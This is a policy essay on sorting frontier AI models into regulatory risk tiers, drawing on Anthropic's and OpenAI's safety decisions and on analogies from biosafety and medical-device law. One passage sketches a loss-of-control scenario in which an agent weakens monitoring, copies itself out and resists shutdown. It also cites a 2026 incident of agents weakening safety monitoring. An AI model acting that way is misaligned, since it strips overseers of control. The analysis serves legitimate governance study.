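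A regulator who doesn't trust any single probability can compare the worst cases instead. Decision theorists define the regret of a choice as how much more it costs than the best alternative. Across the range from 0.1% to 10%, the largest regret from choosing the higher tier is $45 million, and the largest from choosing the lower tier is $455 million, so minimising the largest regret favours the higher tier. With these costs and the same lowest estimate, the method favours the higher tier whenever the highest estimate is above about 1.9%. Someone will give an estimate that high for almost any frontier model, so in practice the method will almost always favour the higher tier.

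### When it pays to wait for more tests

A perfect test would let the regulator avoid both mistakes. In the example, it is worth at most the expected cost of the cheaper choice without it. That is $5 million at a probability of 0.1%, $49.5 million at 1% and $45 million at 10%. Testing budgets should therefore go first to models near the cut-off, where a test is worth most.

Tests take time, and newer models soon replace old ones. If a model with a 1% probability of belonging in the higher tier stays in use for a year, and both costs build up evenly over that year, keeping it in the higher tier throughout costs $49.5 million on average. With a perfect test that takes three months, the model can spend those months in the higher tier and then move to the right one, which costs an average of $12.4 million plus the price of the test. A test that takes a year saves nothing, because the model is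 out of use by the time the test ends.

Waiting those three months in the lower tier would cost about the same on average, but the cost would take the form of a 1% chance of losing $1.25 billion. If the developer published the weights during that time, moving the model to the higher tier later could not recall them. That is a good reason to settle the grade, or apply the high default, before anyone publishes the weights.

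Real tests also miss some models that belong in the higher tier. A test might catch 80% of them and raise no false alarms. If a model had a 1% probability of belonging in the higher tier, a clean result cuts that to 0.2%, so the model can move down. If the probability was 10%, a clean result cuts it only to 2.2%, which is still above the cut-off, so the model should stay in the higher tier.

### Claude Opus 4

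Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required the next level of safeguards if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. The threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

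In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Every participant's plan still had critical failures. Anthropic considered a factor of up to 2.8 acceptable and a factor of five or more a significant additional risk. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. That seems right for such a small trial, since a score of 22% in the internet group would have pushed the factor above 2.8.

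Other tests gave conflicting results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling out the danger and scores above 80% as evidence for it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. On 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on 17, one fewer than an earlier Claude model did and far short of the 27 that would have caused concern.

The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, was also in the uncertain zone on both virology tasks, scoring 55% and 63.5%. Anthropic still kept it at ASL-2, citing a factor of 1.70 in the planning trial and a review by outside experts. So even with a written default, Anthropic had to decide how much doubt was enough to trigger it.

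Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company acted early because it wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them and expected to have to improve them through use. Anthropic called the step precautionary and said it might return the model to ASL-2 if further study showed that the model was below the threshold.

### ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out long tasks. It rated the system "High" for biological and chemical capability, a level it defines as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" of this. It reasoned that earlier models had already been close to that level, and that several small gains can together bring a model up to it.

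Grading each model only by comparison with the previous one can miss a large cumulative gain. Ten successive gains of 10% compound to a 2.6-fold increase, although no single release looks alarming.

The test results were mixed here too. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 had averaged 1.5. On 15 hard virology questions, it did no better than o3. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse harmful requests, and rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale of one to ten. They expected it to be most helpful to graduate students with laboratory experience, and warned that its mistakes could set back even semi-experienced people by months.

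In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, praised OpenAI for rating the system High without definitive evidence. Fortune (2025) reported that the rating had triggered extra safeguards, including refusals and expert review of suspicious requests. In an online review titled *ChatGPT Agent*, a critic who tracks AI companies' safety claims complained that OpenAI had not said whether it had the security controls required for the High level. A cautious rating protects people only if the company carries out the measures it requires, and outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had done so.

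### What followed

Both companies kept their precautions for later models. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating for the same reason, and later rated GPT-5.5 Instant High in both biology and cybersecurity, the first Instant model to receive that rating. Anthropic was still applying ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 5.

In February 2026, nine months after the decision on Opus 4, Anthropic (2026) described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

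The trial by Hong and colleagues shows how hard it is to move a model back to a lower tier. The top of their estimated range, a factor of 2.62, is just below the 2.8 that Anthropic called acceptable. But Anthropic's figure was for written plans, and the trial measured bench work with older models, so the trial couldn't justify a lower tier for a model released in 2026.

Anthropic reported that it had been able to implement ASL-3 at reasonable cost. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it wasn't sure its model had crossed one. Being unable to rule it out was enough reason for the company to protect its own model, but a weak argument for asking competitors to do the same.

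Cybersecurity went differently. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, its highest level, in the model that became GPT-6 Astra. It tightened security and paused internal work that used the model without meeting the new controls. By 1 September it had concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company had tested Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and experts had used it to break out of a hardened browser and take control of a hardened operating system.

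The provisional grade lasted 25 days and turned out to be right. Because of it, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities, and warned that the extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. A deadline of a month or two would have been reasonable in this case, but in biology it would have passed before the question was settled.

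### New medical devices

American law sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration and labelling. Class II devices also need special controls for their type, and Class III devices need approval before sale. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a new type of device goes into Class III automatically, "regardless of the level of risk" it poses. A new kind of finger splint could therefore start in the same class as a new kind of heart valve.

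A manufacturer can have a device moved to a lower risk class through De Novo classification, which Congress created in 1997. It has to show that general controls, or general and special controls together, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Originally, it also had to apply through the ordinary route for devices that resemble existing ones and be turned down. The National Law Review reports that this extra step kept most companies from using the procedure. A 2012 law let them apply directly, according to the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation (De Novo) Summaries*. The procedure therefore did little for its first 15 years, which is a warning for anyone who defends a high default by pointing to the right to challenge it.

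The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* explains that once a device has moved to a lower risk class, later manufacturers can cite it as a precedent. This spares them some of the expensive work the first company had to do.

The law doesn't treat every lack of information this way. When the FDA classifies a type of device on its merits, the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* makes the class depend on the stakes. If nobody knows enough to say which controls would make a device safe, it goes into Class III if it supports life, is important for preventing damage to health, or presents a potential unreasonable risk of injury. Otherwise it goes into Class I. The cost calculation also favors a lower class for a device that can't do much damage, because its C_under is small.

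Evidence about risk is harder to gather for AI models than for medical devices. A device has an intended use, so its maker can test it on consenting patients and measure the results. A frontier model has no single intended use, and the people most at risk from a virus engineered with its help may never have used it. Precedents are also less reliable for AI. A new splint may closely resemble one from ten years ago, but after a series of small improvements, an AI model can be far more capable than the one the series began with. Approval before sale would also come too late to prevent someone from stealing a model during training.

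### Modified micro-organisms and unfamiliar germs

The EU's Directive 2009/41/EC covers laboratories and factories that work with genetically modified micro-organisms. The user assesses the work and puts it into one of four classes, from no or negligible risk to high risk. If the class is in doubt, Article 4 requires the stricter protective measures, unless the user provides enough evidence, in agreement with the authority, to justify weaker ones.

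The wording has two features that would suit AI. It requires stricter measures without declaring the work dangerous. It also gives an outside authority a say in whether the evidence is good enough, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI made that judgement about their own models.

But a laboratory usually knows the original organism and the gene it has added, so it is often choosing between neighbouring risk classes. The developer of a frontier model may not know which harms are possible at all. Strict containment also helps the laboratory, which wants to keep its organism inside. An AI developer wants to give its model to millions of people, so equally strict containment would leave it without a product.

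Biosafety guidance for unfamiliar germs is more graduated, with moderate precautions when little is known and the strictest ones when there is a specific warning sign. Laboratories work at four biosafety levels, with level 4 for the most dangerous agents. The third edition of the World Health Organization's laboratory manual sets level 2 as the minimum for samples about which little is known. The American manual *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* requires close relatives of level 4 agents to be handled at level 4 until there is enough data to confirm or change the level.

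The appropriate tier also depends on the activity. In early 2020, when the virus that causes COVID-19 was new, the WHO advised biosafety level 2 for routine diagnostic work and level 3 for growing the virus.

An AI regulator could similarly start unfamiliar models in a middle tier and modified versions of top-tier models in the top tier. It could require stricter precautions when a developer tests a model with its safeguards off than when customers use it through filters. But related models are a weaker guide to a new model's risk than related microbes are to a new microbe's. A successor trained with far more compute can do things its predecessor could not, so the predecessor's tier makes sense only as a minimum. A moderate default is also safer for a germ in a level 2 laboratory, where only a few trained people are exposed to it, than for a product on general release.

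### Acting before the evidence is in

The "evidence dilemma" described in the *International AI Safety Report* is a dispute about which risk tier a model should get by default. The report's 2025 edition mentions two kinds of policy that might ease the dilemma. One triggers safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, which makes the default tier low. The other requires developers to provide evidence of safety before release, which makes it high. A government that adopts either policy therefore decides in advance whether the public or developers will be worse off when the evidence is inconclusive.

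Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong proof before regulating leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Harms are easier to study when they have already happened and are simple to measure. AI companies also hold much of the relevant information and have close ties to the people who study it. The three researchers point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports.

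Their argument is strong against a low default that requires nothing of developers, because the missing evidence may never appear under such a rule. It is a weaker argument for restricting a model, because biased evidence can hide a danger, but the size of that danger can't be inferred from the bias.

A regulator can apply the cost calculation to the two kinds of rule separately, because each duty has its own cut-off. In an invented example, a reporting duty costs $1 million and prevents $500 million of harm if the model belongs in the higher tier, so it is worth imposing at any probability above 0.2%. A six-month delay costs $500 million and prevents $5 billion of harm, so its cut-off is 9%. If the probability is 1%, the regulator should require the reports and allow the release.

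Opponents of high defaults point out that delay can also hurt people. A model that finds software flaws helps the people who fix them, and a model that is skilled in virology may speed up work on vaccines. These losses are hard to see because nobody can identify the people a delayed model would have helped. A regulator also gets more blame for a disaster it allowed than for a benefit it postponed, so it may set C_over too low without noticing.

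Placing models in a high tier by default can also favour large companies. Anthropic's security measures for ASL-3 included more than 100 controls, and much of the cost of such measures is no lower for a smaller company. A requirement that costs $50 million would take 0.5% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales, but 50% at one with $100 million. The larger company can also more easily afford the tests needed to move its model to a lower tier.

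This concern is most serious if the default reaches well below the frontier, because few small companies train the largest models. A legal default also removes a disadvantage for cautious companies, since under voluntary rules a company that places its own model in a high-risk tier bears costs that its rivals can avoid. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic separated the safeguards it would adopt regardless of what other companies did from those it recommended for the whole industry, partly because the strictest safeguards were hard for one company to achieve alone.

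A high default is easiest to justify when the possible harm is severe and irreversible and the safeguard is narrow. Anthropic's filters for Opus 4 blocked a small range of content about biological weapons and did not affect most users, so the company lost little if its caution was unnecessary. For harms that are mild, common and easy to correct, such as poor advice about software, a low default with good incident reporting is less burdensome.

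A high default also makes the ranking less informative as more models are placed in the top tier only because nobody could rule out a danger. A public register could address this by recording whether each grade came from a finding or from the default. GPT-6 Astra's entry would have changed from "not ruled out" to "confirmed" on 1 September 2026, while Claude Opus 4's biology entry would still have been "not ruled out" nine months after its release.

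## Setting the number of tiers and the duties in each

A boundary between two tiers matters only if a developer's duties change when a model crosses it. If neighbouring tiers carry the same duties, the regulator can merge them and avoid disputes over where a model belongs. The number of tiers therefore depends on which duties are available and how finely anyone can measure danger.

### What a tier can require

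METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the voluntary safety policies of twelve AI companies. Nine of them have capability thresholds, which work as boundaries between tiers. The policies contain these duties:

| Duty | Purpose | Policies that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Security for the model's weights | Preventing theft | 11 of 12 |
| Safeguards on use, such as refusals and monitoring | Preventing misuse after release | 12 of 12 |
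| Tests that try to bring out the model's full ability | Avoiding a grade that is too low | 7 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting release | Keeping the model from customers until its safeguards are ready | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting development | Preventing harm before release | 8 of 12 |

A tier can also determine when a duty begins. Under OpenAI's policy, a model rated High needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Earlier safeguards make sense for a model that can break into hardened networks, because filtering customers' requests does not contain an agent working inside the company.

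Some duties are more burdensome than others, so each is worth imposing at a different level of danger. In the earlier invented example, a reporting duty was worthwhile once the chance that a model was dangerous passed 0.2%, and a six-month delay only once it passed 9%. These two thresholds define three tiers: no extra duties, reports alone, and reports plus a delay. A fourth tier would require another duty.

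### The Oxford proposal

Caputo and colleagues propose sorting models by expected harm instead of ability alone, in a 2025 memo written after a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. Assessors would have to consider who might misuse a model, what those people could do with it, and how likely they are to get past the safeguards. Governments would supply information about what terrorist groups can do, because AI companies are badly placed to find out.

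Their illustration has four tiers: "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". In a real system, the number of tiers and the boundaries between them would depend on how much risk society will accept. They want governments and the public to decide this, although companies currently do.

They suggest drawing the boundaries on a grid of likelihood and severity. For example, an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious harm might both be acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5% might both be unacceptable. If one limit on expected harm (T) lies behind all four judgements, they reveal how much worse the serious harm (S) is than the insignificant one (s):

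0.85s ≤ T < 0.95s and 0.01S ≤ T < 0.05S, so 17s < S < 95s

The serious harm has to be between 17 and 95 times as bad as the insignificant one. Any such grid contains a judgement like this, even if it is unstated. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far more than 95 times as bad as a minor fraud, so a 1% chance of it would be unacceptable under the same limit.

Cybersecurity is the memo's best example of a risk suited to numerical tiers. Security experts know roughly how much damage attacks did before AI, and existing reporting systems will pick up many new attacks. Caputo and colleagues expect small harms to come before large ones, because attackers will exploit weak systems before they can break into well-defended ones. Assessors could then correct their estimates before the worst attacks become possible.

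According to the memo, the possible outcomes of a loss of control vary so much that probably no one can yet estimate their severity, and damage to fundamental rights seems hard to express in numbers at all. When a risk can't be quantified, the memo proposes using scenarios, in which experts write out a harmful sequence of events in advance. The top tier corresponds to the whole sequence, and lower tiers correspond to parts of it.

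In a hypothetical loss-of-control scenario, an agent might weaken its developer's monitoring, copy itself to outside computers, and keep running after staff try to stop it. The 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents weakened the company's safety monitoring would then count as a partial occurrence. Outsiders can check whether such an event happened more easily than they can check a probability. But if a model's grade rises only after part of the scenario has occurred, the stricter duties take effect after something has gone wrong. Testers can reduce this delay by trying to provoke the early stages in a controlled setting.

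If even scenarios can't be used, Caputo and colleagues fall back on tiers of capability, which is where most companies start. Capability tests are simple to run and don't require an estimate of how many people want to cause harm. But they give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and they don't show what would happen if its safeguards failed.

### Required safeguards or a risk budget

Once a model has a tier, either the developer or the regulator chooses its safeguards. Under a risk budget, the regulator sets the highest acceptable risk, and the developer picks any combination of safeguards that keeps the model's risk within that limit. Alternatively, the regulator can require particular safeguards in each tier, whatever they cost.

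In an invented example, the limit is $100 million of expected harm a year and a model starts at $400 million. A filter halves the risk for $5 million, monitoring cuts it by 40% for $3 million, and identity checks for customers cut it by 30% for $1 million. If the safeguards work independently, using all three leaves:

$400 million × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = $84 million

The model is now under the limit, at a cost of $9 million. If the developer later invents a cheaper filter that works as well, it can switch without waiting for a rule change. Caputo and colleagues think this freedom could encourage companies to invent better safeguards.

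The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions, however. If the jailbreaks that beat the filter also evade the monitoring, the monitoring adds nothing and the remaining risk is $140 million, which is over the limit. The starting estimate matters even more. If the true starting risk is $40 million, the model needed no safeguards, and if it is $4 billion, the three safeguards still leave $840 million.

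Required safeguards avoid this problem because a regulator doesn't need to know the exact risk to check that a developer has installed them. Caputo and colleagues think this approach may be better while the science of safeguards is young, or when regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk. They give protection against weight theft as an example of a measure that may be worth requiring at any cost. The main disadvantage is that a list of safeguards goes out of date, so a company can comply with an old list while attackers use new methods.

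A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring developers to secure model weights in every upper tier and allowing a budget for misuse safeguards in cybersecurity, where there are records to check the estimates against. In biology and loss of control, a budget would mostly reward the developer with the most optimistic model of the risk.

Neither approach helps much for the most capable models. Caputo and colleagues point out that attackers can currently remove or get around safeguards, so an extremely capable model may be unacceptable whatever its developer does. They would keep such a model off the market until its safeguards were strong enough to resist attackers.

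### Measurement error and the number of tiers

Suppose a test scores danger on a 100-point scale, with errors that follow the standard bell curve and have a standard deviation of five points. About two-thirds of scores are then within five points of the truth. If true scores are spread evenly within a tier that has neighbours on both sides, each of its two edges causes mistakes for a share of models equal to about 0.4 × error ÷ width. Together:

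share in the wrong tier ≈ 0.8 × error ÷ width

With tiers 20 points wide, this gives 0.8 × 5 ÷ 20, or 20%. With tiers 10 points wide, the exact figure is about 39%. The mistakes happen in a strip along each edge of a tier. The strip stays the same width when the tiers are narrower, so it takes up more of each one.

| Tiers on the scale | Width of each | Models in the wrong tier (interior tiers) | Models in the wrong tier (whole scale) |
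|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 points | – | 4% |
| 4 | 25 points | 16% | 12% |
| 5 | 20 points | 20% | 16% |
| 10 | 10 points | 39% | 35% |
| 20 | 5 points | 63% | 60% |

The last column is lower because the top and bottom tiers each have only one boundary where a model can cross into another tier. This column is based on the assumption that true scores are spread evenly over the whole scale.

Doubling the error has the same effect as halving the width of the tiers. If the standard deviation were ten points, a regulator would need tiers 40 points wide to keep the interior error rate at 20%.

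Estimates of expected harm are likely to be much less accurate than this five-point test. A natural choice is to set boundaries at $10 million, $100 million, $1 billion and so on, so that each tier covers a factor of ten. If a typical estimate is wrong by a factor of about three, which is half a tier on this scale, 39% of the models in an interior tier get the wrong grade. If it is wrong by a factor of ten, 63% do, and each tier would have to cover a factor of 10,000 to bring that back down to 20%. For biological misuse, where expert estimates can easily differ by a factor of 100, this leaves room for two or three tiers.

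The margins proposed by Caputo and colleagues reduce the more dangerous kind of mistake. The burden of proof on anyone who wants to shrink a margin would also rise with the tier. These invented margins show the effect on a scale with five tiers:

| True boundary | Margin | Score at which a model moves up |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 60 | 15 | 45 |
| 80 | 20 | 60 |

With an error of five points, a model whose true score is 80 now has only about a 1 in 30,000 chance of missing the top tier. But about 90% of the models with true scores between 60 and 80 are also placed there. Because the margins grow, the three middle tiers shrink to 15 points each, while the top tier doubles to 40. Generous margins may therefore make a system with many tiers work like one with few.

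Having many tiers is reasonable if the duties rise gradually. With ten tiers, a model placed one tier too high may need 60 hours of outside testing instead of 50, which hardly matters. A wrong grade does the most damage when a boundary triggers a large, all-or-nothing measure, such as a halt. So a regulator could use a sliding scale for the amount of testing but only one or two boundaries for limits on release.

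### Tiers in the EU Code of Practice

A developer can demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk by signing and following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under the passage METR quotes, signatories define "systemic risk tiers" for each risk they identify. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and they can also take account of its propensities (how it tends to behave) and estimates of the risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

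The Code also calls for signatories to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. It is mainly useful for checking whether safeguards will be ready in time. If a developer gives a 25% chance of reaching the next tier within six months, and the safeguards for that tier take nine months to build, there is at least a 25% chance that the safeguards will be late.

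The 2025 survey of biology experts showed that such forecasts can be far too slow. A developer should therefore start work on the next tier's safeguards at the early end of its forecast, even though some of the work will prove premature.

Because each company defines its own tiers, the same model could get different grades from different signatories. A regulator can use the grades to compare one company's models over time, but it must compare two companies' definitions before it can compare their grades.

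### How the companies define their tiers

The companies' biological thresholds look similar but differ when applied. Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold was significant help for people with a basic technical background. OpenAI's High level requires that a model give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft's High level includes meaningful help for people with moderate skill, such as a science degree, in developing and delivering a known weapon.

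OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline shows the total gain in capability since that year. A comparison with today's tools would make each new model look less significant as AI models and search engines improve. Meta's thresholds depend instead on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If that means going beyond what competitors' models already allow, a company could release a model as dangerous as a competitor's without crossing the threshold, because the competitor released first.

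*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment by SaferAI, found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors and warned that this could let standards fall across the industry. SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

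| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. Most of the companies could therefore improve a good deal by adopting practices already in use. Such a company would score lowest on analysis and evaluation, the part that covers setting boundaries, which is consistent with the dangers being hard to measure.

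Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. A tier is supposed to fix duties in advance, so a company that only promises to consider a pause has committed to very little in its top tier.

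The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than its framework requires. The scoring also involves subjective judgement, by the assessment's own account. The scores are good evidence that outsiders can't predict what these companies will do when a model crosses a boundary, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the companies are.

### Counting autonomy, generality and intelligence

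The Future of Life Institute avoids separate thresholds for each hazard. It counts how many of three properties a system has to a high degree and attaches duties to the total:

| Tier | Trigger | Duty for training | Duty for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the three | None | None |
| 1 | One of the three | None | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Two of the three | Registration | An approved assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
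| 3 | All three | Prior approval of a safety and security plan | Certified formal proof that the system meets its specifications |
| 4 | More than 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 per second in use | Banned until an international agreement lifts the cap | Same ban |

A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex actions in the real world without much human oversight. It has strong generality if it can do and learn many tasks it was not specifically trained for. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

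The scheme is easy to explain, but it replaces one difficult measurement with three yes-or-no judgements. Suppose assessors have a 10% chance of getting each property wrong, independently of the others. A system that has two of the three properties will then get the wrong total about 25% of the time. Counting also treats the properties as equally dangerous, so a self-driving car and a protein-folding program can share a tier although they pose quite different dangers to people.

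Developers can meet the duties in Tier 2 and above only if someone can produce the required evidence. The institute compares its Tier 2 assessment to the one required of American nuclear power plants, whose operators must show that the yearly risk of a meltdown is below one in a million. No assessor can currently support such a figure for a frontier model. A formal proof that a system will never resist being turned off is even harder to produce. The institute expects AI that can write proofs to make such guarantees possible. It proposes that developers replace unverifiable neural networks with code that meets a formal specification.

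GPT-6 Astra belongs in Tier 3 by these definitions because it is general, works at expert level and took over a network without human help. Unless its developer could supply the proof, placing it in that tier would effectively ban its release. People who think such systems are too dangerous to sell may welcome that result, but they could propose the ban directly.

### American hazard levels and the nuclear comparison

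*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US proposal from November 2026, would instead have the government set AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would do this jointly. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

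The plan is based on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Federal examiners stationed inside the leading companies would have full access to facilities and models, and would check whether each model's safeguards match its risk.

Nuclear regulators can sort facilities by how much of each radioactive material they hold. For a building with several materials, they can divide each amount by its limit and add up the fractions. A hypothetical building with 60% of the limit for one material and 50% of the limit for another has a total of 1.1 and belongs in the higher category. This works because physicists know how much harm a given amount can do, and because measuring the material doesn't change how it behaves.

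AI has no agreed measure of danger equivalent to the quantity of a radioactive material. Training compute is the closest, but nobody can convert it into an estimate of harm, and a small model trained on a larger one's outputs may be more dangerous than its compute suggests. Test scores measure dangerous abilities more directly, but they depend on how hard the testers try and on whether the model can detect that it is being tested. Scores for different abilities also can't be added together the way amounts of radioactive material can. A model with 60% of the skill needed to make a virus and 50% of the skill needed to attack a hospital may be unable to do either, even though the total exceeds 100%.

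Six months is also very short. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a different American plan, OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, and concluded that the plan's main requirements depend on things that don't exist yet, including methods for evaluating severe risks, measures of loss of control, and a supply of certified assessors. The institute expects these to take several years to build.

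The deadline looks achievable for a first cyber scale, since testers already have simulated networks of different difficulty, but UK AISI and its partner needed five months for Zero Energy alone. Six months is enough to write provisional levels for biology, but not to settle them with laboratory trials. Any level for loss of control would rest on argument and a few incidents.

Biosafety levels are a more realistic model for AI than nuclear categories. Experts assign a biosafety level by judging the organism and the work being done with it, and they are more cautious in some cases where little is known. A government that followed this model could admit that its AI levels are expert judgements, and revise them as such. If it borrowed the nuclear vocabulary, people might assume that each level was based on a measured quantity.

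It seems that examiners could do some of their work without agreed standards, although according to the proposal nothing else works without them. Before anyone agrees on whether a model belongs at level 3 or level 4, examiners could see that the company has left its weights poorly protected or has ignored a warning from its own staff.

Regulators can measure a developer's revenue and spending exactly. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on an American bill called the FRONTIER Act, describes three classes of developer. It reports that "large" developers need $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, while "very large" ones need $5 billion and $10 billion. Roughly five companies are in the top class. An accountant can classify nearly every company this way, but the class reflects the company's resources and doesn't rank its models by risk.

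### When every leading model reaches the top tier

A ranking is not useful to a busy regulator if all the models it has to watch have the same grade. OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, its highest level. But in AISI's test, GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra needed, and at 39% of the cost. Because the top tier has no upper limit, a model can become much more dangerous without triggering any new duties.

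Combining hazards into one grade crowds the top tier further. If a law puts a model in the top tier whenever any one of its hazards gets the top grade, every additional hazard is another chance of a mistake. With three hazards and a 10% chance of wrongly giving each one the top grade, a model that doesn't belong in the top tier has a 27% chance of ending up there.

Separate grades for each hazard avoid this, and most company frameworks already use them. They also fit the evidence better. In tests, Kimi K3 was good at resisting requests for help with biological and chemical weapons but attempted cyberattacks. Separate grades would let a regulator demand better cyber safeguards without also demanding more biological ones. More grades mean more mistakes. If each of three grades independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 49%. But each mistake affects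 only the duties for that hazard.

Another remedy is the Code's requirement that companies describe a tier their model hasn't reached. A company whose models have reached its highest tier, as OpenAI's have in cybersecurity, would have to describe a higher one. The obvious candidate is the ability to take over a hardened network while an alert security team tries to stop the attack, which Zero Energy did not test.

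An extra tier at the top helps only if testers can tell when a model reaches it and the tier adds a further duty. Both conditions seem possible to meet in cybersecurity. In biology, models already pass most of the quick tests, so a higher tier would need new, slower tests. A company that has already restricted access, tightened security and paused some internal work has few duties left to add except a halt.

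### Duties that loosen as a boundary approaches

A company loses almost nothing by promising strict safeguards for a tier its models are far from reaching. When its models get close, keeping the promise means delaying products and losing customers, and the people who wrote the duties can usually rewrite them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific over time without a clear justification. Companies often don't publish a record of changes with reasons, so outsiders struggle to tell whether a company revised a duty for good reason or to avoid meeting it.

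Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is the most important example. Its earlier policy tied stronger safeguards to capability thresholds and, according to METR, included conditions for halting both release and development. The new policy separated the safeguards Anthropic would adopt regardless of what other companies did from those it recommended for the whole industry. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers of a November 2026 statement criticising the company cited its decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause.

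One of Anthropic's reasons was that its biology results had been too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made them weak evidence for persuading governments and other companies to act. This is a good reason to stop relying on the thresholds to warn the whole industry, but a weaker reason to relax a company's own duties, because the earlier policy required the stronger safeguards when it was unclear whether a model had crossed one.

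Anthropic also argued that one company would struggle to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Competition strengthens this argument, because if one of five companies with similar models pauses, the other four can still serve its customers, possibly with weaker safeguards. But Anthropic already had competitors when it published its first policy in 2023, so competition alone can't explain the change. The company may have learned, just as the promise began to matter, how expensive it was or how little others would follow.

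Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections but loosened its commitments for future tiers, where the duties were hardest to meet and the tests were least clear.

An automatic halt can also distort the grading, because a company that must stop work when a model crosses a boundary has a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't. Without the halt, the company's assessors may be more candid. Anthropic raised its grade for one kind of misalignment risk six months after it softened its policy, though one case can't show that the softer policy was the reason. Using an outside assessor would address the same problem while keeping the halt.

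Companies don't always loosen their duties under pressure. OpenAI paused some internal work in August 2026 when it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. This promise was easier to keep because OpenAI had a clearer test in cybersecurity than Anthropic had in biology, and because the pause was short and covered only part of its work.

California's law gives such promises some legal force, since a large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. But the developer chooses its own thresholds, and the law allows several tiers without requiring them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation and notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Violations are hard to prove when thresholds are vague, and the fine would do little to deter a company that expects a delay to cost $500 million. Duties written into the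 law itself would be harder to loosen. They would also apply to Anthropic's competitors within the law's reach, which would ease the difficulty of adopting the strictest safeguards alone.

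## Contesting and revising a model's tier

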